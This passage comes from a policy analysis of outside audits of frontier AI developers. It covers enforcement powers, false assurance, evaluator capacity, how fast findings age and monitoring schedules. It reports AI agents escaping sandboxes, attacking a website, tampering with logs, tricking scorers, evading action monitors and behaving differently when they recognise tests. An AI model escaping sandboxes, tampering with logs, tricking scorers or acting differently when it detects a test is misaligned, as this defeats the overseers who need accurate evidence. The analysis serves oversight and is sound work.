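| Legal order | Make the company stop, change or withdraw a model | Quick under emergency powers, otherwise months or years | It needs a suitable law and enough evidence |
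| Developer's own decision | Stop a test or release | Minutes | The company bears the cost of stopping |

Publicity probably works best when customers can compare products, as they could with face analysis. An internal research model has no customers, but bad publicity about it can still alarm employees, legislators and competitors.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators turn to government only after the company's senior staff and oversight bodies have failed to deal with a serious concern. This order gives the company a chance to fix problems quietly, but it is too slow for an emergency. An evaluator who sees agents attacking a hospital should be able to tell the authorities without waiting for a board meeting.

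OpenAI says its internal advisory group and the board's safety committee both reviewed its response to the July incident. Its published plan does not describe any decision by the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether directors demanded anything executives had not already proposed.

Whether losing certification would change what frontier developers do is still untested, because the state schemes have barely begun. The loss would matter more if customers insisted on a certificate or the law required one. The White House accord has no penalties, so a company that fails an audit under it risks little beyond bad publicity.

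Legal orders influence developers more than any other outside measure. The US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was binding in a way that no evaluator's report could be. The experiment in Gujarat also suggests that honest audits have more effect when a regulator will punish the violations they reveal, since nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the factories most likely to face severe penalties.

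Even a powerful regulator would have struggled to match OpenAI's ability to stop its agents in June. Staff knew about the message board and could have ended the tests that day, whereas outsiders did not know there was anything to stop. An evaluator could make the company more likely to use this power next time, for example by triggering a realistic alert without warning and timing how long staff took to pause the activity. The company could also require staff to explain to its board's safety committee any decision not to pause after a severe alert.

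### Whether audits give false comfort

Some critics worry that outside assessments can do harm by giving people false reassurance. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York's law as too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A job applicant who reads that a hiring tool has a ratio of 0.9 might think the tool is fair, even though the audit does not cover discrimination by age or disability.

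People could easily make a similar mistake about frontier models. Someone who knew only that METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release could have concluded that OpenAI had its internal agents under control, but the evaluation did not test that. Such a mistake can hurt victims when a certificate also protects the company in court.

Supporters of outside assessment can reply that developers will reassure the public with or without it. IBM's own figure for its error rate on darker-skinned women was about a fifth of the one outsiders measured. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had restored limited internal access to a model that had got round its sandbox. The company had tested new safeguards on the model's past misbehaviour and judged that they missed only minor incidents. The next day it disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during tests it had deliberately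 run without those safeguards. An outside assessor could have asked where the safeguards did not apply.

Outside findings can also make a developer's own report less reassuring to readers. METR, for example, disputed the evidence behind Anthropic's assurance about automated research.

The reply does not fully answer the critics, because people may trust an independent organisation even if they would have doubted the company. Little direct evidence exists on whether customers or officials become less careful after a frontier developer passes an audit. Auditors can reduce the danger by stating prominently what they did not examine, how much assurance they can give and when their conclusions expire. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a simple pass mark or a certificate that gives legal protection, and much less to a report that lists the remaining faults.

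## Whether outside checking can keep pace with AI development

Auditors can give their conclusions an expiry date, but for frontier AI it may be very soon. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. To stay current, outsiders need qualified people, enough time, and tests that still work for the latest models.

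### Few evaluators, many models

A few organisations do much of the deepest outside checking. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. METR already had a team of six with access to Anthropic, so two of the leading developers now rely partly on the same evaluator.

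METR's public list of model evaluations, a rough guide to its capacity, has nine reports for 2025 but only two for the first nine months of 2026. METR was also assessing whole companies in 2026, which probably left less time for individual models. In May it had no measurement of task length for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it says limited capacity may force it to skip some releases.

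Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and that a role without one "can't be audited" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). An audit team of six could not come close to meeting that standard at a frontier developer, though it could examine one subject well.

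Demand for audits is also growing, and Johnson reports that California and dozens of countries want to make them compulsory. The largest developers can easily afford a few hundred thousand dollars for a limited audit, but spending more does not immediately increase the number of people qualified to do the work.

### The arithmetic of delay

Even a standard test of a new model usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a few practice tasks to find the tools that bring out its full ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. This should take a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair, so staff often have to restart. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones.

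Developers do not always allow that long, as the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found. Publication can add further delay. METR wrote down its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 but did not publish them until 47 days later (METR, 2026), after it had released a deeper assessment of Anthropic.

METR's measure of progress shows how much can change in the meantime. It expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), a METR team, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. After t months, it will have grown by a factor of

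2<sup>t/3.6</sup>.

A year contains about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase. The table shows how a finding ages if the trend continues.

| Age of the finding | Growth in task length | Task length, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours |

With annual audits, such as Illinois will require from 2028, the models in use when an audit begins could therefore handle tasks ten times as long as the models covered by the previous audit could. If the auditor also takes three months to publish, each finding will be 15 months old before a new one replaces it, and task length will have grown 18-fold. With quarterly audits and reports published two weeks later, task length will slightly less than double before new findings replace the old ones.

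Waiting for outside checks sets a developer back less than these figures might suggest. The EU code's guideline for most tests is 20 working days, and the length of tasks the best models can complete grows by about 20% in that time. A competitor that did not wait would gain at most that much, and less if the waiting developer continued its research.

### Why task length is only a rough guide to risk

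METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Models do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), a critic of popular AI forecasts, compares benchmarks with data on real use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

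The measurements are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rates in the table are therefore more reliable than the hours.

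Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI systems can complete do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that improves from four-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks might become able to finish an attack on a company network, while one that improves from 40 hours to 80 might gain no new dangerous skill. Even so, after a tenfold increase in task length, an auditor should not assume that last year's conclusion still holds.

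### Tests that models outgrow

A test can't distinguish between the best models once they pass nearly all of it. METR's tasks were close to that point in early 2026. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated task length of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it had added harder tasks.

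Harder tests are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two people on every task would take

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialists' work and could easily cost over $1 million. This cost rises with task length. If models improve tenfold in a year, an equally demanding set would need 320-hour tasks. At the same hourly rate, the timing would cost over $10 million, and each specialist would spend eight working weeks on a single task. Evaluators can estimate the times instead, but then they know less about what a good score means.

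### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator might plant evidence of fraud in a company's files and ask a model to organise them, to see whether it will help hide the fraud. If the model notices that every email has the same timestamp, it may suspect a test and behave better than it would at a real company. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an alignment test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be under evaluation. 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, though a model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour.

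Krywko describes a study by Transluce that kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so the effect is harder for researchers to spot.

A developer's own tests, like outside ones, are less reliable if the model can recognise them. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when the company is testing them. OpenAI also monitors its models while staff use them for real work, when there is no test to recognise. Outsiders who can only send requests to a model can't see the records of this monitoring, but evaluators embedded in the company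 could. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, as one of three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is not enough.

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that reading records of real use doesn't help anyone anticipate problems that have not happened yet. Evaluators still need artificial tests for those problems, and must make the tests realistic enough to be convincing.

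### Continuous reviews and reviews after a change

Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously check whatever changes fastest. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

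An auditor might conclude that a developer's monitors cover all its internal agents, as long as nobody changes the monitors' settings. Software could compare those settings with the approved ones every hour. This check could catch a change like the one that interfered with Anthropic's monitors in METR's test, but only if somebody already knew which settings were important.

Reviews triggered by incidents have a similar weakness, because someone has to recognise the incident. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in June 2026 and let the tests continue, so a rule that called in auditors after "serious incidents" would probably not have applied. A better rule would be triggered by events that a computer can record, such as an agent taking administrator control of a server.

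Automated monitoring may also become less reliable. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, nearly half of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that could see only its actions, about three times the highest share for earlier models. However, the model refused to attempt an escape in most runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

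Standard contracts could shorten the wait before an assessment starts. OpenAI signed its November agreements 65 days after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by about half in that time. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of the promise. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a starting point for shared terms on independence and publication. The signatories also ask each developer to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, which would improve the evidence but give the existing evaluators more assessments to do.

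### AI tools that read the evidence

AI can read far more records than a small team of people. The METR and Redwood Research investigators at OpenAI relied heavily on AI, although METR calls the AI agents they used "often-unreliable". One AI classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the exercises' scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories. Combining them lost a useful distinction, because false logs can also mislead the people monitoring the agents.

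The tools also did not prevent a basic misunderstanding. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

AI tools have been more useful for narrower jobs, such as finding cases of cheating in GPT-5's written reasoning in 2025. METR also uses AI and keyword searches to flag suspicious test runs, which people then check. These reviewers can correct false alarms but may never see the suspicious runs that the screening missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would help them estimate how many it misses.

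These tools should improve along with the models they examine, but they may improve more slowly in the skills auditors need most. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

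### Whether insiders have kept up

A developer's own staff have an important advantage in keeping up with its models, because they see unreleased models first. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports one estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.7 times as fast as before, which rose to about 1.9 times once the estimate included more internal models.

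But insiders have also been slow to understand their own AI systems. OpenAI's staff did not realise in June what their agents were doing, and Anthropic missed its own models' break-ins for months. Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise how much its own progress had accelerated. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version, so this is an informed reading rather than a finding by METR.

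Outsiders had underestimated the acceleration as well. Mowshowitz notes that METR had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 15% to 30% for the year. METR reached its higher estimate only after studying Anthropic's internal data. Someone who had seen only the public models could still have argued that, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos, the pace had not changed.
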